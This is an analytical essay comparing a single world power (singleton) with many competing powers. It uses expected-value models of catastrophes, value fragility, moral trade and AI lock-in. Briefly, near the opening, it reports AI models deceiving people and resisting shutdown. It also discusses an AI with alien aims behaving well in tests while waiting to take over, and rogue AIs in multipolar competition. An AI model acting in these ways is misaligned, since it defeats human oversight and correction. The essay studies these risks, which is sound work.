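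He also draws on how current models behave. They learn human concepts early, from human writing, and fairly simple training has made them behave well in ways that carry over reasonably well to new situations. By 2025, researchers had seen models deceive people and resist shutdown, among other misconduct, but mostly for goals that humans can recognise, such as finishing a task. Carlsmith had not yet seen an especially worrying case of an AI going rogue for a strange long-term goal, and he warned that this could change quickly.

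Carlsmith lists serious difficulties with this approach. An AI that pursues a distant outcome under a ban on lying may find a way to take over without lying. If the ban has too little weight, the AI will break it under pressure, but giving it too much weight makes the system useless. A system with alien aims might behave well in tests because it is waiting for a chance to act. Good behaviour when an AI could not take over is also limited evidence of how it would behave when it could. Carlsmith thinks the approach might work, but he still calls relying on superintelligent systems with alien motives extremely dangerous.

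In the baseline model, this argument mainly affects the chance of ending up with a wrong permanent goal, g, and does not change f. An AI that accepts correction has not locked anything in. But an obedient AI could also serve a dictator, and if the dictator used it to lock in the world's goals permanently, the loss would depend on how far the dictator's values were from the right ones.

### What the loss fraction does to the ranking

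With g at 0.5, the singleton's expected loss is half of f. The multipolar world loses 9.1% throughout.

| Assumption about the wrong goal | f | Singleton's expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| Errs by no more than 5% on any possible future | 0.1 at most | 5% at most |
| Break-even point | 0.18 | 9.1% |
| Baseline | 0.5 | 25% |
| Five factors that nobody steers | 0.97 | 48% |
| As bad as the reference future is good | 2 | 100% |

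Cutting f from 0.5 to 0.1 lowers the singleton's loss from 25% to 5% and reverses the baseline result. On these numbers, someone who agrees with Grace or holds the forgiving kind of bounded view should therefore prefer the singleton.

The reversal is easy to undo. It assumes a 50% chance that the goal is exactly right. If every achievable goal is at least a little wrong, g is 1 and the break-even value of f drops from 18% to 9.1%. With f at 0.1, the singleton then loses 10%, slightly more than the multipolar world. Average f also has to include large errors, which Yudkowsky thinks are more likely than near misses. With g back at 0.5, suppose that nine in ten wrong goals destroy 10% of the future's value and the tenth destroys all of it. Average f is then 0.19, and the singleton's expected loss is 9.5%, again slightly more than the multipolar world's.

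## Whether dividing power avoids the same loss

The multipolar world's 9.1% loss leaves out any shortfall in the centuries between catastrophes. Let m, the quality level, be the share of the reference future's value that the multipolar world produces in a good century. The world then keeps

m / (1 + rd)

of the total, or m/1.1 with the baseline's r and d. The baseline sets m at 1. If m is 0.1, the multipolar world keeps only 9.1% and loses 90.9%, so the baseline singleton, which keeps 75%, is far better.

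The two futures score equally when m = (1 + rd)(1 − gf), which is 1.1 × 0.75 = 0.825 at the baseline. For each quality level, the table shows how bad a wrong goal would have to be for the singleton to score as low as the multipolar world.

| Quality level m | Multipolar world's expected loss | Break-even f |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.1% | 0.18 |
| 0.9 | 18% | 0.36 |
| 0.825 | 25% | 0.5 |
| 0.5 | 55% | 1.09 |
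| 0.1 | 91% | 1.82 |

Below m = 0.55, the singleton scores higher even if a wrong goal destroys everything. The multipolar world could score higher only if a wrong goal led to a future worse than an empty world. The comparison therefore depends on m at least as much as on f. A drop of 0.1 in m lowers the multipolar world's score by nine percentage points, while a rise of 0.1 in f lowers the singleton's by five.

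### Many rulers, none with the right values

Many people who fear a singleton with slightly wrong values expect a balance of power to reduce the loss. Carlsmith examines that expectation by extending value fragility to a world of many agents. Multipolar value fragility is the claim that if several powerful agents each have values at least slightly different from the right ones, and all optimise hard, the future they shape will be worth very little by the right values.

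This could happen in two ways. The agents might merge their goals into a single compromise because each gains from the bargain, and the world would then develop as if one agent with a wrong goal were in charge. Yudkowsky expects sufficiently intelligent agents to behave roughly like this, though Carlsmith notes that this prediction needs its own evidence. Alternatively, the agents might divide up the universe, with one filling its galaxies with paperclips, another with staples and a third with thumb-tacks. The variety adds nothing for someone who sees no value in any of these objects.

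If every agent's goal destroys the same share f, then m = 1 − f. A singleton whose goal was certain to be wrong would also keep 1 − f, but the multipolar world would suffer its catastrophes as well.

Among the reasons for doubt Carlsmith considers is that with more agents, there is a better chance that one of them has the right values. He points out that this drops the claim's premise without refuting the claim, and that an exact match is unlikely even among many agents. But suppose that each of many actors independently has the baseline singleton's 50% chance of a right goal, and that those with wrong goals waste half of what they own. Dividing power then makes an average of about 75% almost certain, but this is no higher than the singleton's expected share, and catastrophes cut it to 68%.

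That result assumes value is proportional to resources. On the bounded view used earlier, where the best future contains ten units of good and value levels off, actors with good goals can produce over 99% of the possible value with half the resources. If actors with wrong goals waste everything they control, the expected share of possible value is 50% under the singleton and 90% in the divided world. For anyone who holds the forgiving kind of bounded view, this is a good reason to prefer many powers, provided their errors are independent. They may not be, since developers who train similar systems on similar text could all make the same mistake.

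Rivals might also prevent one another from optimising to an extreme. Each might get 90% of what it wants, while an unopposed ruler would reach 99.9999%, and perhaps most of the damage happens between those two levels. Carlsmith could not think of a convincing example of this. An agent confined to a tenth of the galaxies can still fill that tenth with paperclips, so rivalry helps only if it limits how agents use their shares as well as how large the shares are.

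Carlsmith is more interested in the idea that agents who have to deal with each other produce something healthier than any of them planned, as an ecosystem might. But it isn't clear why the result would be better by the right values. He says he has no very strong explanation of why having many powers would help, and he invites readers to supply one.

Fragility could also make the powers more hostile. An agent that finds a rival's ideal future worthless has much more to gain from seizing control than one that could live happily in that future. Carlsmith suggests that credible commitments to share power might reduce the danger.

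### What moral trade could add

Moorhouse and MacAskill offer a more developed case for many powers in *Convergence and Compromise*, published by Forethought. They doubt that most people will come to share the right values and act on them. But a minority might, perhaps as few as one person in a million, and it could get much of what it wants by trading with everyone else. In this kind of moral trade, at least one side makes the exchange because it thinks the world will be better for it. Similarly, a collector who badly wants Roman coins with Julius Caesar's portrait can buy most of them while owning a tiny share of the world's wealth, because most owners would rather have the money.

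In a simple example, two groups share the Milky Way and 1,000 distant galaxies. Group A holds the right values, gives every galaxy equal weight and owns a tenth of everything. Group B owns the rest and cares mainly about the Milky Way, valuing the whole of it at 90 points and each distant galaxy at 0.01 points. Whatever B builds is worthless by A's values. A offers B its tenth of the Milky Way in exchange for 800 of B's distant galaxies.

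| | Before the trade | After the trade |
|---|---|---|
| A owns | 10% of the Milky Way, 100 distant galaxies | 900 distant galaxies |
| B owns | 90% of the Milky Way, 900 distant galaxies | All of the Milky Way, 100 distant galaxies |
| B's score out of 100 | 90 | 91 |
| Share of the universe put to good use | 10% | 90% |

Both groups gain, and m rises from 0.1 to 0.9. The multipolar world now keeps about 82% of the reference future's value, more than the baseline singleton's 75%.

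The trade works because B is easy to satisfy. If B also counted every galaxy equally, it would give up one galaxy only in return for another, and m would stay at 0.1. The groups could still agree to build something both value. For example, people who care only about bliss and people who care mainly about wisdom might create a society with plenty of both. But a group that owns nine-tenths of the universe would agree only if the shared project gave it more than 90% of everything it could want.

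Two equal groups can at most double their value by making a deal, since each already gets half of what it wants without one. Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* (2026) points out that a hundredfold gain would require a project nearly ideal for a hundred value systems at once. Groups with similar values can also gain less from a deal. For example, two groups that both prize worship but have different gods may have less to offer each other than either has to offer an environmentalist.

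Moorhouse and MacAskill therefore ask how much bargaining power the right values would have among people who always want more resources. They guess that altruists will be about ten times as common in this group as in the whole population, so if one person in a hundred is altruistic, altruists would make up about 10% of the group. This estimate does not account for the possibility that the altruists disagree with one another or are wrong.

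### Why many owners need a way to act together

Another kind of trade works better when everyone wants more without limit. In Forethought's example, a million people each own a galaxy and can fill it either with simulations of themselves or with flourishing civilisations. Each person values a galaxy of their own simulations a thousand times as much as a galaxy of civilisations, but they value the civilisations no matter who owns the galaxy. If they all choose civilisations, there are a million galaxies of them, which each person values a thousand times as much as one galaxy of their own simulations.

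A second example shows how much this depends on coordination. In it, there is $100 trillion to spend, and people value their private projects five billion times as much as the shared good.

| Who decides | Basic needs | Private projects | Shared good |
|---|---|---|---|
| One person | $400 | Nearly $100 trillion | $0 |
| Ten billion people acting separately | $4 trillion | $96 trillion | $0 |
| Ten billion people acting together | $1 trillion | $0 | $99 trillion |

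Dividing money among many people doesn't increase spending on the shared good unless they can also commit to paying for it together. With some other preferences, dividing it without that commitment reduces the spending, because a single ruler runs out of private things to buy sooner than ten billion people do.

This coordination is hard to achieve through voluntary agreements. A contract that requires everybody to sign fails if one person refuses, and if it needs only 90%, each person can hope that others will contribute instead. People could even alter their own minds to stop caring about the shared good, and then nobody would ask them to contribute. Forethought therefore favours wide participation under one or a few governments that can tax.

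A world government with lasting power to tax everyone would be a singleton in the sense used here. Some of the best arguments for dispersing power therefore support a democratic singleton at least as well as a world of independent powers. The result also depends on what people want. Many people today seem to give a fixed share of their money to good causes, regardless of how much good it does. If that habit persists, coordination will not increase the share.

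### Threats

The ability to make binding deals also makes threats more effective. Moorhouse and MacAskill imagine that Bob cares about animals and Alice does not. Alice can commit to mistreating vast numbers of them unless Bob hands over resources. If he complies, she uses the resources for things he thinks worthless, and if he refuses, the animals suffer. Either way, the world is probably worse by Bob's values than it would be without Alice.

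Carrying out even a few threats could cancel the gains from trade. Suppose a share t of all resources goes into carrying out threats, and each unit of harm counts w times as much as a unit of good. In the two-group example, m would be about 0.9 − wt. If w is 10, the top of MacAskill's tentative range for the weight of suffering, m falls to the break-even level of 0.825 when t is 0.75%, and the harm cancels all the good when t is 9%.

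Threats that succeed also do damage. People with good values may be less willing to threaten others, so they would tend to lose resources to extortion without gaining any from it. Moorhouse and MacAskill aren't confident that every party would accept a legal system that reliably prevented threats, or that such a system would last. They have not studied the subject closely, and researchers publish little on it, partly because spreading the ideas could make threats more common. The value of t is therefore very uncertain, and m is highly sensitive to it.

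Another obstacle is that a majority may ban something a minority values greatly. People who bargain after they have satisfied their ordinary wants may also care about every additional galaxy and sell fewer of them. And if only a few people hold power, it is less likely that any of them has the right values.

The paper discussed in the forum thread *Should we make grand deals about post-AGI outcomes?* suggests that even two alternative systems might allow comparison, healthy competition and moral trade. In March 2026 one commenter replied that war, threats and a wasteful race for the resources of space were also important possibilities. The commenter would prefer the United States and China to build one superintelligence together, aimed at the good. That would be a singleton formed by agreement, so this way of avoiding threats brings back the danger of permanently locking in a wrong goal.

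### What competition selects for

Moral trade requires groups that can decide what to do with their resources, and competition may remove that freedom. In *When Does Competition Lead to Recognizable Values*, the AI researcher Beren Millidge (2026) describes the usual fear that AI systems will copy themselves until resources run short, and that those spending anything on aims other than growth and power will lose ground until none of them remain. In a separate essay, Millidge gives the example of AIs that devote themselves entirely to colonising space and so expand faster than friendly ones that also help humans. Friendly AIs' values could also drift as they learn from one another, since nearly every random change would move those values away from ours.

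A small difference in growth is enough to undo an equal division of power. Suppose two equal groups of AIs settle space. One grows by 2% a year, while the other spends a tenth of its surplus on helping people and grows by 1.8%. The second group's share drops from a half to about 12% after 1,000 years and about 1% after 2,300, while the baseline covers a million years.

The process would stop if the groups ran out of unclaimed space and could defend what they held. Selection might also favour better values for a time. Moorhouse and MacAskill note that people who care about the distant future tend to save more, so their share of wealth should grow. But patient people can have bad goals, and an early settlement might fix the shares before patient people have had time to increase theirs.

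In his talk, Millidge mainly argues that we shouldn't expect competition to destroy all value. Plankton compete fiercely in a fairly uniform ocean but remain diverse. Human values also came out of harsh competition. Groups that cooperated beat individuals who didn't, and affection, anger and a sense of fairness helped people reward partners and punish cheats. A society of AIs might develop something similar for the same reasons.

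Millidge lists the conditions this would require:

- many agents with roughly equal power;
- interactions from which both sides can gain;
- a need to guard against cheating and deception;
- memory and reputation;
- good communication;
- limited computing power, so that agents rely on rules such as "do not steal" instead of calculating every case.

AIs might not meet all of these conditions. A few could become much stronger than the rest, or two could have directly opposed goals. They might merge, or read one another's minds so well that cheating became impossible and the values that guard against it were no longer needed. With enough computing power, they could work out exactly when betraying others would benefit them. Millidge thinks such a world could still have a lot of cooperation, though perhaps nothing a moral philosopher would recognise as values.

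Commenters on the LessWrong version, *When does competition lead to recognisable values*, objected that the cooperation need not include humans. One wrote that companies have reputations and keep agreements, but that a world with nothing except companies would be dead. Another distinguished friendship from alliances of convenience, which end when they stop being useful. A third noted that humans are kind mainly to others of similar power and have treated most other species badly. Millidge largely agreed, answering that competition can produce goodness, as it did in human evolution, but does not do so reliably.

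These objections weaken the case for a high m considerably, but a multipolar world has an advantage that the formula leaves out. Millidge observes that people could learn from faults in the first powerful AI and build better ones, and that a population of mostly well-behaved AIs could contain a rogue one much as societies contain criminals. Containment works only if attack is not much easier than defence; otherwise, one rogue AI may be enough to cause a catastrophe.

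### Whether people keep their influence

Competition could lower m without replacing anyone's values, by making human wishes matter less. Kulveit and colleagues describe this happening in the economy and the state, and add a cultural mechanism. Societies could not last if their beliefs left their people dead or unable to work, but that limit would disappear if AI did the work. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use language models, suggests an early stage. People will probably compete with teams of humans and AI assistants before they compete with independent AIs. If such teams win business while their work reflects human values less and less, important parts of society could drift away from those values even while people still work in them.

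*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of rough notes on the paper by Kulveit and colleagues, finds the paper's economic argument unconvincing. People would lose their wages but could still own the capital, which their AIs could invest for them. Even if AIs earned wages, cheap copying might push those wages down to subsistence, and governments could tax the rest. With truthful AI advisers, the few dozen people who run the leading states and AI companies should see a disaster coming and be able to agree on how to avoid it. The notes therefore treat extreme concentration of power among humans, or misaligned AI, as about ten times more likely than a future in which alignment succeeds but everyone still loses power.

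That would be better for the people at the top than universal disempowerment, but it may do little for m. A handful of owners have fewer values among them, so moral trade is less likely to include the right ones.

The notes also argue that a gradual problem leaves time to respond. An economic model in *Organizing Intelligence* (2026) gives some reason for caution, because a small improvement in AI can suddenly wipe out human firms when each firm is either all human or all machine. Humans lose ground continuously when firms combine the two kinds of labour. The model is about employment, not political control, though a sudden loss of work would leave people less time to organise.

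*Why do we need social singularity?* expects public resistance, which could slow the decline. How well resistance works may depend on the number of powers. The Schwartz Reisman Institute's *David Duvenaud reflects on post-AGI workshop* summarises a game-theoretic argument by Liam Patell of the research organisation GovAI that competition between states can leave citizens' welfare intact under certain conditions, such as when there are only two states.

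The notes themselves go on to describe a stronger version of the threat. In this scenario, about twenty leading AI companies compete alongside several rival blocs and hundreds of firms that adapt the companies' models. Those that hand more control to slightly misaligned AIs get ahead, and people adopt beliefs that justify it, such as indifference to what happens in twenty years. Those who insist on truthful AI become a shrinking minority. There are too many competitors for a few leaders to settle matters among themselves, so this threat is more serious for a world with many powers than for one with two.

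### An 80% chance of survival and a tenth of the value

For the future as a whole, MacAskill supposes that humanity has an 80% chance of surviving this century and that a surviving future achieves on average 10% of the value of the best feasible futures. Eliminating the risk to survival would then add 20% × 10% = 2% of the best future's value. Making every surviving future as good as possible would add 80% × 90% = 72%, or 36 times as much. Raising the average from 10% to 12.5% would add as much value as eliminating the survival risk. *Convergence and Compromise* puts his revised estimate of the average at 5–10%.

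The 10% is an average over all surviving futures, including any that singletons control, so it does not justify setting m at 0.1. If half of those futures were multipolar and the rest averaged at least zero, the multipolar ones could average at most 20%. With the baseline's catastrophes, m could then be at most 0.22, far below the break-even level of 0.825.

The same average also rules out a singleton as good as the baseline's, which keeps 75% of the best feasible value. If just one surviving future in seven kept that much and the rest kept nothing, the average would exceed 10%. Anyone who accepts MacAskill's figure must therefore be more pessimistic about singletons as well. If singletons also keep 10%, then gf is 0.9, and a multipolar world with m = 0.11 does equally well. Combining m = 0.1 with a singleton that keeps 75% would mean judging the multipolar world more strictly than the singleton.

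MacAskill also notes that a world that only narrowly avoids extinction is more likely to be badly coordinated, so its future is probably worth less. The rate of catastrophes and m are related in a similar way, because a world that suffers 909 collapses in a million years is unlikely to have the reliable contracts that moral trade requires.

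## Which losses are permanent and which are only delays

The baseline multipolar world goes through 909 catastrophes but loses only 9.1% of its value, because it recovers from every one. In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit (1984) showed how much depends on recovery by comparing three outcomes: peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of people, and one that kills everyone. He believed most people would see the greater difference between peace and the first war, but he thought the difference between the two wars was very much greater. Civilisation is only a few thousand years old, and Earth should stay habitable for at least another billion, so if the surviving 1% can rebuild, nearly all of history is still to come.

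If rebuilding takes ten centuries, the first war causes a loss of ten of the baseline's units, and the second a loss of up to 10,000. Parfit pointed out that people who care more about science, art and moral progress than about total happiness should also consider the second war far worse, because the highest achievements in all three would come in later centuries.

Bostrom (2003), in *Astronomical Waste*, compared extinction with delay. He estimated that our supercluster of galaxies contains about 10¹³ stars and that each could support ten billion people, so every second's delay in settling it forgoes more than ten trillion lives. But galaxies last for billions of years, while any delay we could realistically affect would last years or decades. Bostrom concluded that cutting existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than ten million years, which is 1% of a billion.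 In the baseline's million-year future, one percentage point of terminal risk is worth 10,000 years.

He noted that people who hold a "person-affecting" view should weigh delay more heavily. On this view, what matters is how things go for people who already exist or will exist whatever we do. A long delay would mean that everyone now alive dies before the benefits arrive, so for them the loss is permanent.

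### What a setback costs

In *Shaping humanity's longterm trajectory*, Toby Ord derives a general formula for the value lost to a delay. He plots the value of humanity at each moment as a curve, so the area under the curve is the total value of the future. A delay of length d shifts the rest of the curve to the right. The value per century is v₀ now and vₑ at the end.

The slide opens a gap at the start, which Ord fills with d more centuries at the present level, worth v₀d. If something outside human control sets the end date, the slide also pushes the last d centuries past that date, and those were worth vₑd. The delay therefore costs

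(vₑ − v₀)d,

provided that value changes little over a period of length d. The cost depends on how good the final centuries would have been, but not on how many centuries there are in total.

If the end date moves with progress, humanity still lives through every stage after a delay, only later. It also gets d extra centuries at the present level, which adds v₀d. Ord's essay *On the Value of Advancing Progress* (2024) compares speeding up progress to skipping an early track on an album that keeps getting better. The listener reaches the best songs sooner but hears one fewer. A delay is like playing an early track twice.

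In the baseline, the world produces nothing during a recovery, so the gap is worth zero instead of v₀d. With a fixed end date, each century-long setback removes one unit of value. If setbacks delay the end date instead, the world still has its 10,000 good centuries, spread over about 11,000 calendar centuries, and the multipolar loss drops from 9.1% to zero. The singleton still loses 25%, because a wrong goal halves the value of every century, whenever that century comes. Any flaw in the singleton's goal would then make it the worse future.

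Some of the endings Ord lists, such as the sun's death, an asteroid or a supervolcano, would come at the same time whatever civilisation did. Others, such as nuclear war, exhausted resources or a slow build-up of bureaucracy or decadence, depend on what civilisation does, so they would come later if progress were slower. A world of armed rivals seems more likely to end in one of these latter ways. But if such a world can destroy itself, some of its catastrophes may be terminal, and the baseline doesn't include terminal catastrophes.

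A setback may also be worse than a pause. In *Existential Risk and Growth*, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024) imagine a shock that returns the world to its condition in 1924. The yearly risk of extinction may have been lower then, but the world would have to go through the nuclear standoffs and biotechnological hazards of the past century again. They write that with enough repetitions, a catastrophe would presumably be inevitable. If each repetition had a 1% chance of ending civilisation, the chance of surviving 909 of them would be about one in 9,000.

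### When one catastrophe in a hundred is terminal

Suppose one catastrophe in 100 is terminal. The baseline has 0.1 catastrophes per century of normal life, so the terminal hazard h is 0.001 per century. On average, civilisation gets about 1/h = 1,000 good centuries before it ends, instead of 10,000. The multipolar world therefore loses about 90% of the reference future's value, and the singleton, which loses 25%, becomes the much better choice.

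The exact share that the multipolar world keeps is

(1 − e^(−hT/(1 + rd))) / (hT),

which reduces to the old 1/(1 + rd) as h approaches zero.

| Share of catastrophes that are terminal | h per century | Multipolar world's expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 9.1% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.00001 | 13% |
| 1 in 2,300 (break-even) | 0.000044 | 25% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.0001 | 40% |
| 1 in 100 | 0.001 | 90% |

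On these numbers, someone who prefers the multipolar world has to believe that fewer than one in 2,300 of its catastrophes would be terminal. The length of the future made no difference when the world always recovered, but now it matters a great deal. With h at 0.001, the multipolar world still has the smaller loss if the reference future lasts less than about 440 centuries.

Once h is this high, the setbacks themselves hardly matter. A world that recovered instantly would also have about 1,000 good centuries. Time spent recovering only spreads those centuries over a longer period, as in Ord's case where the end date moves.

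A catastrophe can do permanent damage without being terminal. Suppose that none is terminal, but each lowers the value of all later centuries by 1%. After n catastrophes, a good century is worth 0.99ⁿ of its original value. In the earlier case, 0.99ⁿ is the chance that none of n catastrophes has been terminal, so the expected value of every century is the same in both cases, and so is the expected loss of 90%. The damaged world never ends, but after 909 catastrophes a good century is worth only about a nine-thousandth of what it was at first.

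Ord calls a permanent proportional loss a "diminution". He also asks whether a supposedly permanent change would have come about later anyway. This test is hard for a scar to pass, because people can often rebuild a ruined city or rediscover a lost technique. An extinct species or a burned painting is more likely to be a permanent loss, though it's hard to believe that either would reduce all future value by 1%. If every scar healed after 100 centuries, the multipolar world would lose about 17% rather than 90%.

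A catastrophe can be terminal even if people survive it. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) counts a collapse as irreversible if the survivors permanently lose the conditions for restoring a viable civilisation. They could recover without rebuilding today's institutions or technologies. The paper also points out that failure to recover by a particular date does not prove that a loss is permanent. People living 500 years after a collapse might not know whether it was irreversible.

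Even human extinction might not end civilisation permanently. In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), MacAskill thinks it more likely than not that another species would eventually rebuild civilisation if most other mammals survived. If none did, he gives aliens around a 50% chance of settling our part of the cosmos. If these civilisations were as good as ours, preventing extinction might be worth 75% less than it seems. But another species could take hundreds of millions of years to evolve, so this makes little difference over the baseline's one million years.

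### Whether the danger will pass

So far h has stayed constant for a million years. Thorstad's *High risk, low reward* starts from the same assumption in what he calls the Simple Model. Every century is worth v, and in each one civilisation has a probability r of ending. (Thorstad's r covers only terminal catastrophes, so it corresponds to h here.) The chance of surviving i centuries is (1 − r)ⁱ, and adding up the centuries gives

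V = v(1 − r)/r.

The entire future is worth four centuries if the risk is 20% per century, and 999 centuries if the risk is 0.1%, which is about the same as the thousand good centuries above.

In this model, removing all risk for N centuries adds only N centuries of value. A world government that kept everyone safe for 100 years and then dissolved would add one century of value. Thorstad also lets value grow. If the nth century is worth n times as much as the present one, the future at 20% risk is worth 20 present centuries instead of four, which is still very little compared with 10,000.

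The picture changes if the danger is temporary. The astronomer Carl Sagan suggested that civilisations pass through a dangerous period after they invent powerful technology, and that those which learn to limit its use come out safely. Thorstad models this "time of perils" as N centuries at a high risk r, followed by a much lower risk s for ever after:

V = [1 − (1 − r)ᴺ] × v(1 − r)/r + (1 − r)ᴺ × v(1 − s)/s.

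This is an average of the values of a permanently dangerous world and a safe one, weighted by the chance of reaching safety. With r at 20% and s at 0.1%, the future is worth about 640 centuries if the danger lasts two centuries, but only about 15 if it lasts 20. Thorstad compares the short period to having a 20% chance of dying on each day of a weekend, and the long one to having that chance every day for a year. Spending heavily to survive the weekend makes sense, but in the second case you will almost certainly die whatever you do.

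The next table applies the idea to the baseline, on the assumption that the multipolar world has no terminal risk after the perils end but still has ordinary setbacks.

| Terminal risk per century during the perils | Loss if they last 1 century | 5 centuries | 20 centuries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10% | 14% | 26% |
| 20% | 27% | 70% | 99% |

One century of danger at 20% risk is enough to make the multipolar world score worse than the singleton, but at 1% risk per century it still scores better after almost 20 centuries of danger.

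Setbacks can keep a world in danger for longer. Suppose that reaching safety takes 50 uninterrupted centuries, that a catastrophe happens once every ten centuries on average and sends the world back to the start, and that one catastrophe in 100 is terminal. The chance of ever reaching safety is then about 40%. If setbacks didn't undo progress, it would be 95%. If safety took ten uninterrupted centuries instead of 50, it would be about 98% even with the resets. A world with frequent catastrophes therefore needs defences that it can build quickly or that survive a collapse.

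Thorstad doubts that the risk will fall as far and as fast as the hopeful case requires. Sagan and Ord expect humanity to become wiser, but Thorstad objects that they say little about how. One possibility is greater unity, since a united world would care about everyone's survival, while a single country cares mainly about its own citizens'. But unity would make survival at most 20 times as important to a country with 5% of the world's people, and less than seven times as important to India or China, which each have more than 15%. This answers only part of the case for a singleton, because a singleton could also overcome coordination problems among rivals.

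Space settlement is another hope. It would protect against asteroids and supervolcanoes, but Ord estimates existential risk over the next century at one in 10,000 from all natural causes and one in six overall. Thorstad questions whether a few colonists on Mars would be safe from a superintelligent machine that controlled all life on Earth. Settlements light years apart would be safer, but they are many millennia away. A civilisation has a 95% chance of surviving 50 centuries if the risk is 0.1% per century, but a chance of about one in 70,000 if the risk is 20%.

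Trammell and Aschenbrenner offer an economic reason for optimism. The probability of surviving for ever is e^(−H), where H is the hazard added up over all time, so civilisation has a chance only if the hazard shrinks towards zero fast enough to keep H finite. For example, a risk that starts at 1% per century and falls by a twentieth each century adds up to 0.2, which gives an 82% chance of survival. At that chance, the baseline's two futures would score about the same.

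In their model, better technology raises the hazard, but a planner can lower it by giving up some consumption. A poor society takes risks because it badly needs the extra consumption. As people get richer, extra consumption adds less to their lives and survival becomes more valuable, so the planner spends more on safety. If the value of extra consumption falls quickly enough, the hazard rises at first and then falls, and H stays finite. This can happen even if the planner discounts the future.

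Thorstad criticised an earlier version of the model in which consumption, not technology, produced the risk. Trammell and Aschenbrenner think the new model avoids that problem. But Thorstad also objected that actual societies do not choose the best policy. Safety is a global public good, so each country would prefer others to pay for it. Safety research can also create dangers, since a device that can deflect an asteroid away from Earth could also aim one at it. The public goods objection applies especially to a multipolar world, which has no single planner, so the model gives more reason to expect falling risk under a competent singleton than among rivals.

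In a footnote, Thorstad sets aside the possibility that AI ends the time of perils by putting civilisation under one entity that can manage the risks. He thinks the question is too difficult to settle in the paper. It is the central question for this comparison because the entity that manages the risks may also have the wrong goal.

### Evidence on recovery

Modern civilisation has never collapsed worldwide, so the evidence on recovery is indirect. Rodriguez (2022), in *What is the likelihood that civilizational collapse would cause technological stagnation?*, considered whether survivors could repeat the agricultural and industrial revolutions. They would have less access to natural resources and would need to relearn crucial skills. Rodriguez concluded that they could industrialise again, but perhaps much more slowly than the first time. The post is now labelled as outdated research.

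A slow recovery can lose nearly as much value as a terminal catastrophe. *How long until recovery after collapse* divides the path to industrial society into three stages: from foraging to early farming, from early farming to complex pre-industrial societies, and from there to industry. Recovery time depends on how far a society falls. The first climb from farming to industry took roughly 10,000 years. If every catastrophe in the baseline sent people back to early farming and the climb took as long each time, the multipolar world would lose 91% of its value with a fixed end date, even though none of the collapses was permanent.

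*Projections of Earth's Technosphere* (2026) simulates collapse and recovery over 1,000 years, with 200 runs of each scenario. In scenarios prone to collapse, the "duty cycle", roughly the share of time that civilisation is functioning, ranges from 0.38 to 0.91. If the duty cycle is read as the share of value kept, the low end would mean a 62% loss, much worse than the baseline singleton, and the high end a 9% loss, almost exactly the same as the baseline multipolar world. A scenario designed for rebuilding still goes through about 7.5 cycles of recovery.

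These figures depend on the settings the modellers chose, so they are not estimates of what would happen to us, but the pattern is more useful. When a collapse leaves few resources, the next civilisation soon uses them up and collapses too, and the simulated world can go through as many as eight cycles. Low depletion and strong recovery prevent collapse altogether. The baseline's constant rate of catastrophe is too simple, because one collapse can make the next one come sooner.

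### Evidence on the terminal hazard

In 2022, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament asked experts and "superforecasters", people with good records on short-term questions, to estimate risks up to 2100. *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reports that the median expert gave a 20% chance of a catastrophe, defined as the death of more than a tenth of humanity within five years, and a 6% chance of human extinction. The median superforecaster gave 9% and 1%.

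At the same rates, the extinction risk over a full century would be about 7.6% on the experts' forecast and 1.3% on the superforecasters'. If the risk never fell, the whole future would be worth about 12 centuries under the Simple Model using the experts' figure, and 77 using the superforecasters'. In both groups' median forecasts, extinction is also more than a tenth as likely as catastrophe, well above the one in 100 assumed earlier.

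Neither figure can directly replace h, though. The forecasts cover all futures, including those in which a singleton takes over, and an AI that exterminated humanity might itself be the singleton with the wrong goal, so that outcome shouldn't be counted only against the multipolar world. The tournament forecasts also cover only a few decades, while the baseline needs a rate for a million years.

In *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, the Forecasting Research Institute checked 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025 and found the experts and superforecasters about equally accurate overall. That gives little reason to prefer either group's estimate of extinction, and perhaps neither has much skill at forecasting so far ahead.

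Natural risks are easier to bound because the record is long. Trammell and Aschenbrenner cite an estimate that the chance of natural events wiping out humanity is below one in 870,000 per year, or about one in 8,700 per century. If the true rate were at that limit and neither future could reduce it, the multipolar world would lose 46% and the singleton 55%. A hazard that both futures share raises both losses without changing their order. The ranking would reverse only if the multipolar world faced terminal risks that the singleton would prevent.

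### Conquest as an ending

A multipolar world also ends for good if one power conquers the rest and keeps control, even if nobody dies. MacAskill thinks rapid improvement in AI is fairly likely to leave one country or alliance far ahead of all others. If so, choosing a multipolar world now may only postpone the singleton.

How much that matters depends on who wins. Suppose the chance of a lasting conquest is 0.1% per century, and leave out other terminal catastrophes. The world then stays multipolar for about a tenth of the million years on average. If the conqueror is no worse than the baseline singleton, the multipolar path loses about 23%, slightly less than the baseline singleton's 25%. But if singletons that arise by conquest lose 27% on average, the multipolar path loses slightly more than 25%, and accepting the baseline singleton at the start would have been better.

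Conquerors may be worse than negotiated singletons. MacAskill suggests that the people most likely to become global dictators are more likely than others to be sadistic, narcissistic or psychopathic. A negotiated singleton would at least have to satisfy several parties. If conquerors' regimes had, for instance, a 90% chance of a wrong goal, and a wrong goal destroyed 90% of the reference future's value, they would lose 81% of that value on average. The multipolar path would then lose 74%.

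The risk of conquest could also disappear if the powers settle space and star systems prove easy to defend. That would protect a bad division of power as well as a good one.

### How long a lock-in could last

As with the catastrophes, we should ask whether the loss from a wrong goal would be permanent or only a delay. In *AGI and Lock-in*, Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2023) argue that artificial general intelligence (AGI) would make it feasible to preserve almost any set of goals for millions of years, and plausibly trillions. They define AGI as AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as a human. They claim only that this preservation would be possible, not that people will choose it.

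After founders die, nobody can ask them how their written constitution applies to a new case. Part of the argument is that an AGI could store a detailed understanding of their views, or perhaps an emulation of their minds. Random errors need not build up if there are many copies of the stored data, because the chance that most copies contain the same error falls exponentially with their number.

A harder problem is that AI systems might change their values as they learn. Finnveden and colleagues suggest reloading the original system to check for drift, and also giving several copies different background information and letting the majority decide. An extremely cautious regime could make itself more stable by banning philosophical inquiry or stopping technological progress, but this would also keep it from finding out that its goal was wrong.

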